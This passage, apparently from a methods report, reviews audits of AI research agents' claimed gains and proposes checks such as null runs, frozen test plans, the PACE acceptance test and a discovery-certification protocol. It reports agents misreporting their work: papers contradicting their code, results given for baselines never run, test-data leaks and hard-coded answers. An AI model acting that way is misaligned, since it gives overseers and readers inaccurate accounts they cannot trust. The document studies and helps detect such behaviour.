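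Data leaks are more damaging to a claimed gain. Shen and colleagues found seven cases in which test data or correct answers had influenced the training, the tuning or the choice of random seed. Li and colleagues built their supervisor agent to prevent such leaks, but it evidently missed some. The agents may have inherited a few of the leaks from the original researchers' code.

Even a repository that passes both tests may not contain a better method. In another case, the agent raised an AUC from 99.31 to 99.42 over twelve rounds of changes, and the audit reproduced the 99.42. This confirms the reported score, but if the gain was due to chance on those test examples, rerunning the program on the same examples would reproduce it too. Checking whether the 0.11-point gain is a real improvement would require scoring the old and new programs on fresh data.

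The audit didn't do this, because it was meant to check whether the evidence supported the reports. It also covered more repositories than the 105 successes in the AutoSOTA paper, so its results can't be converted directly into a share of those successes. The fairest reading is that most of the released results remain unconfirmed and a minority have specific, documented faults.

### How the auditor changes the count

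The number of faults also depends on who looks for them. Shen and colleagues gave the same 96 repositories to three automatic auditors, all running GPT-5.4. One was their own system, ReAgent. Another was the coding agent Codex, and the third used checks adapted from the earlier work by Shah's group. The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following counts:

| Auditor | Repositories flagged for a mismatch | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
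|---|---|---|---|
| Checks adapted from Shah's group | 94 | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| People, used as the standard | 28 | 28 | 0 |

A study that relied on the first auditor would have reported mismatches in 98% of the repositories, but people confirmed them in only 29%. The auditor's checks were designed for a somewhat different purpose, so the false alarms aren't a fair measure of the original work. They show that a high mismatch rate may come from an auditor that flags too many mismatches.

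An auditor can also wrongly reject a good result by taking shortcuts. In the case with the AUC of 99.42, Codex simplified the experiment to save computing time and mistakenly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and reproduced the reported score.

### ResearchArena's 117 papers

The AutoSOTA agents started from other people's papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes *ResearchArena*, a set-up in which agents had to come up with their own ideas. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. They chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote up the results with only brief guidelines.

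Zhang and colleagues first had an automatic reviewer score each paper from its text alone, on the ten-point scale used by ICLR, a leading AI conference. Then all three agents reviewed every paper again with access to the code and the experimental records. Finally, two of the human authors compared each paper with its files.

| Agent | Score from the text | Score with code and records | Paper contradicted by its files | Too little experimental evidence |
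|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers looked competitive with human work when an automatic reviewer scored the text alone. Their average score fell between those of rejected ICLR papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). But the reviewer barely distinguished the two groups. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones on average, while human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher.

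Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the code. The second round also used different reviewers and more detailed instructions, which could also explain the drop. The comparison by the human authors is stronger evidence because checking whether a paper's numbers match the results file leaves little room for judgment.

The percentages in the fourth column represent 44 of the 117 papers, in which the reported numbers differed from the experimental output or the paper described components or settings that the code didn't use. Kimi Code wrote 30 of them. It spent about four hours on a paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code, and sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run. It also presented new methods more often than any other agent, in 79% of its papers.

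Codex had the opposite weakness. Its reports almost always matched its files, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one random seed. Codex openly presented many of these as pilot studies. As the work on repeated experiments showed, a single run is weak evidence even when it is reported honestly, so a paper can pass the integrity check and still leave its main question unanswered.

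Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. When Codex used faster hardware to repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, its average score with code and records fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

These results are better evidence about reporting than about whether agents beat published methods, because many of the papers, including 87% of Codex's, were empirical studies that didn't propose a method. The overall rate is also hard to use because the agents differed so much. With a different choice of three agents, the 44 could easily have been 10 or 80.

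### A society of agents that checked its own work

The largest collection of agent research so far comes from alphaXiv, a platform for discussing papers before peer review. For twelve weeks from August to November 2026, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a set of chat rooms, and produced 936 studies. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents recorded the source file for each of about 1.92 million published figures. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models with public weights, which made the results practical to rerun.

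Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. In the last week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers could run the code as well as read the paper. According to Times Higher Education, this exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

*Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that testing important review criticisms in this project, by rerunning code and comparing the results with the data, reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. This is the project's hardest count to interpret. Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese outlet, gives the same figure, but both cite an article on the science site Hayadan, so they are not independent confirmation.

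Neither account makes clear whether the study's conclusion or the reviewer's was reversed. In the first case, about half of the seriously criticised studies had reached the wrong answer. In the second, about half of the serious criticisms were wrong, and the studies held up fairly well. Either case is a reason to run the code before deciding who is right, but only the first counts against the agents' findings.

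On either reading, the 156 cases were far from a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 studies are wrong, and reviewers challenge 80 of the wrong ones and 80 of the 900 correct ones. A check of the 160 challenged studies would reverse half of them, even though only a tenth of all the studies are wrong. So the count of 77 is weak evidence about the studies that nobody seriously challenged.

The project also compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without telling the judges which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human preprints, and 9.32 for matching claims to evidence, compared with 7.23. The human preprints scored slightly higher on novelty and significance.

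The rigour scores deserve less weight than the reruns. Both judges were AI models, apparently working from the text, and *ResearchArena* shows that such scores can be a poor guide to what is in the files. The alphaXiv team itself found that agents overlooked coding errors when they reviewed only the manuscript. The team's report has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

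### The counts side by side

The table also includes one study described earlier, in which Chen and colleagues tested agents' fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

| Work checked | What counted as passing | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSOTA repositories, checked by Shen and colleagues | Rerun gave the reported score | 33 of 96, with 92 more uncheckable |
| The same repositories | Rerun gave the score and the code matched the report | 25 of 96 |
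| *ResearchArena* papers, checked by Zhang and colleagues | Paper matched its code and results | 73 of 117 |
| The same papers | Good enough for a top conference | 0 of 117 |
| Disputed cases in the alphaXiv project | Main conclusion survived a check against code and data | 79 of 156, but unclear whose conclusion |
| Fixes for misbehaviour, checked by Chen and colleagues | Top-ranked fix beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark | 10 of 10 |

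A combined survival rate for these projects depends heavily on how the results are counted. The first, third and fifth rows add up to 185 passes out of 369, or 50%. If we use the stricter test for AutoSOTA and *ResearchArena* and count the uncheckable repositories as failures, the same three projects give 104 out of 461, or 23%.

Neither figure estimates the chance that an agent's next claimed gain is real. The AutoSOTA audit checked scores, *ResearchArena* checked whether whole papers were accurate, and Chen and colleagues checked an improvement over a model with no fix. How the cases were chosen matters just as much. Reviewers had singled out the disputed alphaXiv cases as doubtful, while AutoSOTA worked only on papers whose code was available and affordable to run.

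The 96 auditable repositories may also differ from the 92 that Shen and colleagues set aside. If agents that leave complete files are also more careful in other ways, the uncheckable results would be worse than the checkable ones. But the missing datasets may just have been too large to share.

### How much of a gain remains on new data

A pass-or-fail count also treats a gain that shrinks by a tenth in the same way as one that barely survives. For several searches described in earlier sections, it is possible to compare the gain an agent saw with the gain on fresh examples or seeds:

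| Search | Gain during the search | Gain on new examples or seeds | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor on the nanoGPT speedrun | 100 steps | 87.5 steps | 88% |
| Hu and Tang's loop on TREC, 256 selection items | 5.4 points | 4.3 points | 80% |
| Ning and colleagues' chosen programs, freer set-up | about 1.5 points | 0.80 points | about 53% |
| GEPA on TREC, 16 items | 38.8 points | 19.2 points | 49% |
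| GEPA on Banking77, 16 items | 18.8 points | 1.2 points | 6% |
| Hu and Tang's loop on TREC, 16 selection items | 12.5 points | −2.2 points | None |

Hu and Tang's two rows are for the newer model that started from good instructions. These six cases are not a random sample, so their average would be no more informative than the pooled rate above. Most of the gains shrank but did not disappear, and Arbor's barely shrank. The two that nearly or completely disappeared came from searches that chose a winner using only 16 examples.

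New seeds and new examples of the same kind are also a fairly easy test. Gains held up less well when tested on the following year's flights in the flight-delay study and when Anthropic's team applied its weak-to-strong methods to coding.

The large audits cover hundreds of results but mostly check whether an agent's report is accurate. The tests on fresh data measure the gain itself, but only for a few carefully run searches whose designers had kept the data and code needed to check them. To combine the two approaches, a study could start with the 25 AutoSOTA repositories that passed both of the audit's tests and run each agent's program against the original on new data, with several seeds.

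## How to check whether a reported gain is real

Checks on an agent's gain range from reading the agent's log to repeating the work on a new problem. The table lists eight checks, roughly from least to most demanding, so that a checker can stop as soon as one reveals another explanation for the gain.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt | A winner picked from more tries than the paper mentions | Runs that nobody logged |
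| Rerun unchanged code | A gain no larger than chance produces | Overfitting and exploits, which affect every run |
| Freeze the method and the test plan | More tuning, or a new metric, after a disappointing result | Luck already built into the frozen program |
| Rerun it and the baseline on fresh seeds | A lucky seed, or a copied baseline score that is too low | A close fit to the evaluation examples |
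| Score both once on unused data | Selection luck and overfitting | Leaks and patterns that the new data share |
| Have someone code the idea afresh | A gain that belongs to one program and not to the idea | A flaw in the data or grader |
| Try a new dataset or scale | A gain that depends on one dataset or model size | Exploits that work there too |
| Read the code and logs | Exploits, and code that doesn't match its description | Exploits that the reader doesn't recognise |

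Reading comes last because it takes skilled people a long time, but a quick search for hard-coded answers is worth doing at the start.

### Counting attempts and measuring noise

Counting an agent's experiments takes little work if the agent kept a record. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the agents had to save each experiment to version control before scoring it, then log the score, the time and whether they kept the change. Anyone can replay the full history, including the failures.

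Readers can also check a log to see what a system counted as an improvement. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents that share their results started from a program they had already tuned and logged seven further improvements in 93 experiments. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting program, which sounds more like a new measurement than a better method.

Null runs, which repeat a test without changing the agent, show how large a gain chance alone can produce. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran a coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks. The agent solved 25 tasks the first time and 28 the second: it solved six that it had failed before and failed three that it had solved. If the researchers had added a feature between runs, they might have credited it with a gain of 6 percentage points.

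A null run should go through every step the real comparison does. *Phantom Gains* tested a language model twice on 200 mathematics problems without training it further, with one answer per problem. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Much of this noise came from the server, which handled many requests at once. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

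A study may already have the null runs it needs, because studies that compare several ways of training the same model often evaluate the untrained model once for each method. *Phantom Gains* got its 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself from 11 such evaluations.

A few null runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate after ten runs, and 0.5 to 6 times the estimate after three. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline setting three times, which is better than once but leaves a lot of doubt about any one setting.

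The computer can also add noise to scores. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran a self-improving agent's saved programs three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Comparing these results with one another and with the original records separates chance from the effects of a busy machine and of software changes. For scores based on running time, the agent in *BOXBOX* (2026) has instructions to alternate runs of the old and new programs and compare their median times. Alternating the runs makes a temporary slowdown likely to affect both programs.

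### Freezing the method and choosing the number of runs

To freeze a method, the checkers write down the exact program, baseline, data, metric, number of runs and passing threshold before they see any results. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of an agent that edits itself between practice sessions, fixed the tasks, the statistic and 48 new seeds per task in advance, and computed the result once, after every run had finished. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2. Readers can trust that interval because nobody could stop early or pick the best seeds.

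The number of runs depends on the size of the gain compared with the noise. Suppose each method's score varies from run to run with standard deviation σ, and the true gain is δ. With n runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A conventional test at the 5% level requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives:

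n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Detecting a gain of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per arm (16 of the new method and 16 of the baseline). A gain of two standard deviations takes about 4 per arm, and a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 64. The formula assumes σ is known. The usual t-test estimates σ from the same runs, so it needs slightly more, with 17 per arm for a gain of one standard deviation and 6 for a gain of two.

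The right σ depends on whether the claim is about an agent or a finished program. In the flight-delay study, rerunning the agent changed the score more than 50 times as much as retraining a finished program. Showing that one agent beats another by a given amount would therefore take almost 3,000 times as many runs as showing the same difference between two finished programs.

Testing several finalists raises the number again. If five finalists are all no different from the baseline and each gets its own independent test at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of finalists:

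| Finalists | Level for each test | Runs per arm, gain of 1σ | Runs per arm, gain of 2σ | Total runs with baseline, gain of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 21 | 6 | 84 |
| 5 | 1% | 24 | 6 | 144 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 27 | 7 | 297 |

The number of runs per arm rises slowly, but the total rises ninefold because every finalist needs its own runs. Picking one finalist with the selection data and testing only that one usually takes fewer runs.

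### The aerospace agent's noise rule

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a research agent for spacecraft control with several of these checks built in. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. It could search quickly using single runs, but a result counted only after passing an audit.

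The audit first runs the default settings on ten seeds to find their average score and its standard deviation, σ. It then reruns the agent's leading candidates on ten new seeds. A candidate passes if its average beats the default's by at least 2σ and it meets any safety requirement on every seed. Finally, the audit undoes the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter.

| Problem (lower is better) | Default settings | Agent's method | Gain |
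|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target: distance missed, in metres | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0σ |
| Docking around a forbidden zone: penalty score | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2σ |

Both methods passed easily. On the docking problem, the fresh seeds also changed which settings did best. The settings from the best single run, which had scored 0.33 (lower is better), averaged 0.61 when rerun, while settings with a larger network averaged 0.38.

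The 2σ rule protects well against lucky seeds, but it also rejects many small real gains. If both methods are equally noisy and each is run ten times, 2σ is about 4.5 standard errors of the difference in means. A true gain of 1σ would then pass only about 1% of the time, while a conventional significance test would detect it more than half the time. The rule is much better suited to checking a first big improvement over default settings than to a contest in which each new record is slightly better than the last.

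The default's noise can also differ greatly from a tuned method's, so it makes sense to measure both. On the target problem, four of the agent's nine changes seemed unimportant when the audit undid them one at a time, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. That increase is only a third of the default's standard deviation but 13 times that of the agent's method.

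The rule also can't correct for a baseline that is easy to beat. The best of 60 random trials over the same settings reached 0.635 metres, about 13σ better than the default. On the docking problem, though, none of 24 random trials produced a policy that met the requirements. Jain and Linares ran the agent only once on each problem, so the audit confirms the two methods but doesn't show how often the agent would find others as good.

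### Unused data, new code and new problems

The next step is to score the frozen method and the baseline, once each, on data that wasn't used in the search or in choosing the winner. If the team resumes tuning after a disappointing result, the next test needs new examples.

When both methods answer the same questions, the reasoning behind the earlier formula gives n ≈ 8v/δ², where v is roughly the share of questions that only one method gets right. If that share is 10%, it takes about 320 questions to detect a 5-point gain and 2,000 to detect a 2-point gain. A much smaller test can still expose a badly exaggerated gain, and Hu and Tang's check with 64 unused items took only a tenth of their loop's evaluation budget.

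To test the idea as well as the program, the checkers can have several engineers or agents write their own programs from a description, without the original code. In Ning and colleagues' implementation study, more than half of the average gain disappeared at this step. Under the study's cost model, the best use of the budget is to run each new program with one seed, unless writing a program costs at least 9.5 to 13 times as much as a training run, depending on the set-up.

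Confirming a small gain this way takes many new programs. Suppose the scores of programs for one idea vary by 1 point and the idea truly adds 0.35 points. Detecting the gain then takes about 65 new programs, even if the baseline's score is known exactly. A handful of programs can show that an idea fails badly in other people's code, but not that it has a small benefit.

A new dataset is a harder test than new examples from the same dataset. In *AutoScientists*, the agents improved Kermut, a method that predicts how mutations affect a protein, using data from one experiment on how a coronavirus protein binds to human cells. The researchers then froze the new method and applied it to a collection of 217 experiments. Compared with the original Kermut, it raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.657 to 0.700, with improvements under all three ways of splitting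 the data. This is strong evidence that the gain wasn't specific to the development data. However, the agents had optimised only the ranking, and the average squared error got slightly worse, from 0.605 to 0.611, so someone who needs accurate predicted values has no reason to switch.

The last step is to read the code and logs. A reader should look for files the program opened but did not need, constants that match test answers, parts of the described method that never run, and long series of nearly identical submissions. Undoing changes one at a time, as Jain and Linares did, shows which lines produced the gain and so deserve the closest reading.

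### PACE and the decision to keep a change

During a search, an agent makes hundreds of decisions about whether to keep a change, and 16 runs for each would take too much compute. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, June 2026) proposes a test that needs less compute. The agent runs the old and new versions on the same examples and compares them only on those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

The test treats the remaining examples as a series of bets, starting with 1 unit of money. Each bet stakes half of the current money on the new version winning the next disagreement. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the change if the money reaches 20 and rejects it if the examples run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

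This test stays valid however often the loop checks it. If the new version is no better than the old one, each bet is at best fair, so the average amount of money over many such tests can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of these tests reached 20 and stopped there, they alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20, or 1. The chance of ever accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%. With an ordinary 5% test, checking after each of ten equal batches of data and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

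ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy loops in which small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions. The loops used 40 mathematics problems to decide which changes to accept, and ZayxShawn tested the accepted changes on 120 separate problems. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, so one large improvement was available. Greedy loops accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those brought no improvement on the separate problems. PACE accepted one change per run, which was always a real improvement.

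In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. The percentages are rough because they come from three to five runs per setting and a fairly small set of checking problems, but the difference between greedy loops and PACE is large.

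A paired test with a fixed number of examples did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring clear evidence before accepting a change, and less from the betting. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early. In the first experiment, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy loop.

PACE usually rejects small gains, even with plenty of examples. At its standard stake, one loss cancels 1.7 wins, so the money tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 10% of examples, that requires a gain of more than about 2.6 points. A smaller stake would help PACE detect smaller gains, but it would then need more examples to accept a large one.

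Hu and Tang doubt that stricter acceptance rules improve whole runs. They point out that the 5% guarantee applies only to a single change, fixed in advance and tested on fresh examples. Many loops break both conditions. If a loop writes four versions, picks the one that scores best, and tests it on the same examples, the chance of a false acceptance can be as high as 20%. Raising the target from 20 to 80 would fix this if the examples were fresh. Reusing examples from one round to the next has no such simple fix, because the current version and the new candidates may already be fitted to those examples.

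Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit and treats the effect of reusing examples as a question for experiments.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A gain can pass every statistical test for chance even if the agent could have reached the same score using only what it knew at the start, without running any experiments. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discovery Certification Protocol, which is designed to test whether the experiments were needed. Before the agent starts, the researchers register its model, tools, budget and starting information, along with the scoring rules.

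At Gate 1, an evaluator scores the agent's result and the baseline on sealed data. The lower end of the confidence interval for the gain must reach a minimum the researchers set in advance.

At Gate 2, fresh agents with the same model, tools and budget try to match the original agent's score. They get the starting information and any web pages the original agent read, but not its history or any new measurements. They may use any valid method. If even one comes within a small, preset margin of that score, the claim of discovery fails.

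If none of 96 independent fresh attempts reaches the reported score, researchers can say with 99% confidence that each attempt has less than a 4.7% chance of reaching it. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that all 96 fail is (1 − p)⁹⁶, which equals 0.01 when p = 0.0468. More failed attempts would lower this limit.

The 4.7% limit applies to a single attempt. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, 50 more attempts would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one success. If fresh agents find a method in only 1% of attempts, an audit of 96 attempts would miss it 38% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 459 attempts without a success.

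Gate 3 is optional and tests whether feedback helped. The researchers start pairs of new runs from the same saved point. One run in each pair gets the true results of its experiments, and the other gets messages with no useful information. Passing requires the true results to improve the outcome by a preset margin. The researchers also check, on problems with known answers, that the choice between two kinds of uninformative message makes little difference.

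Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on several small problems:

| Problem | Original score | Best fresh agent | Gate 2 | Reached the target with true feedback | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a database | 0.886 | 0.673 | Passed | 30 of 30 | Passed |
| Simulated chemistry | 1.000 | 0.815 | Passed | 30 of 30 | Passed |
| Yacht data | 0.768 | 0.464 | Passed | 9 of 30 | Inconclusive |
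| Radar data | 0.655 | 0.417 | Passed | 16 of 30 | Inconclusive |
| Packing items within limits | 0.935 | 0.936 | Failed | Not run | Not run |

In the four cases that passed Gate 2, none of the 96 fresh agents came close enough to the original score, and no run with uninformative feedback reached the target. The original yacht score was valid, but fewer than a third of new runs with true feedback matched it, so it is useful to repeat the agent's work as well as rescore its output.

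The passes on the yacht and radar data are weaker evidence of discovery than they look. The task was to fill in a table of how well 16 versions of a model perform. Every agent knew two of the entries. The original agent could measure eight more and the fresh agents could not, so the fresh agents were very likely to fail. The control runs for these tasks checked only that an agent could read and write files, not that it was good at solving such problems.

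The protocol is affordable for small tasks. The database audit's 504 model sessions cost $61 in total. But if each fresh attempt cost even a tenth of the $18,000 that Anthropic spent on its weak-to-strong result, 96 attempts would cost over $170,000. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves, but a formal certificate would require an independent authority.

A gain can be real even if it fails Gate 2. The original answer to the packing problem still beat its baseline, although a fresh agent found a slightly better answer without running any experiments. Someone who only wants a better program can stop at Gate 1.

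### An invented gain, checked step by step

Suppose a paper reports that an agent's image classifier scores 83.4%, compared with 81.0% for the best published method. The table shows what happens to this 2.4-point lead at each of the eight steps. The figures after ± are 95% margins of error.

| Step | What the checkers find | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's claim | 83.4% against 81.0% | 2.4 |
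| Count attempts | 200 scored attempts, though the paper mentions 60 | 2.4 |
| Null runs | Ten runs of the published method, tuned with a matched budget, average 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Freeze | Both programs fixed, with 16 runs of each planned | 1.8 |
| Fresh seeds | The averages are 82.8% and 81.6% | 1.2 ± 0.4 |
| Unused data | The same trained models, scored on 10,000 new images | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
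| New code | Eight new programs for the agent's idea, with a standard deviation of 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| New dataset | The agent's program, retrained on different images | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| Larger scale | The same program with a model ten times the size | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Code and logs | The program uses image file numbers, which partly reveal the answer; without them, its lead on the 10,000 images is smaller | 0.7 ± 0.5 |

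Even after the null runs, the lead of 1.8 points could still be mostly luck. One standard deviation is half a point here, and if all 200 programs were exactly as good as the published method, we would expect the best to lead by about 2.7 standard deviations, or 1.4 points. Sixteen runs per arm are enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation. The fresh seeds show that the agent's method is better than the published one on the original images, but also that the reported run scored 0.6 points above the agent's average.

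The lead shrinks further on the new images, which suggests that the search had slightly overfitted to the old ones. The new images come from the same collection and have the same numbering, so testing on them doesn't expose the problem with the file numbers, and a checker has to read the code to find it.

The evidence for the idea is weaker than the evidence for the program. The new programs have a positive average lead, but zero is within the margin of error. If the true gain is 0.4 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 18 new programs. The lead on the other dataset is encouraging, but the larger model shows no clear benefit.

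The paper could fairly claim that its program, without the file numbers, beats a well-tuned version of the published method by about 0.7 points on images of this kind, but not that the lead is 2.4 points or that the idea works in other people's code or in larger models.

### What a paper should report

Besides describing the baseline and what each side spent, a paper that claims an agent has beaten a published result should report:

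- The number of attempts, including those that crashed or that the team abandoned.
- The number of null runs and the standard deviation of their scores, for both the new method and the baseline.
- The selection score and the held-out score side by side, with a margin of error for the held-out gain.
- When the team froze the method, how many finalists it tested afterwards, and how many times it used the final test data.
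- The number of fresh seeds, with the result for each one.
- Every test with new code, a new dataset or a different scale, including those that showed no gain.
- Any exploits the team found, and how it counted those attempts.
- The final program, the code for the baseline and the agent's complete logs.
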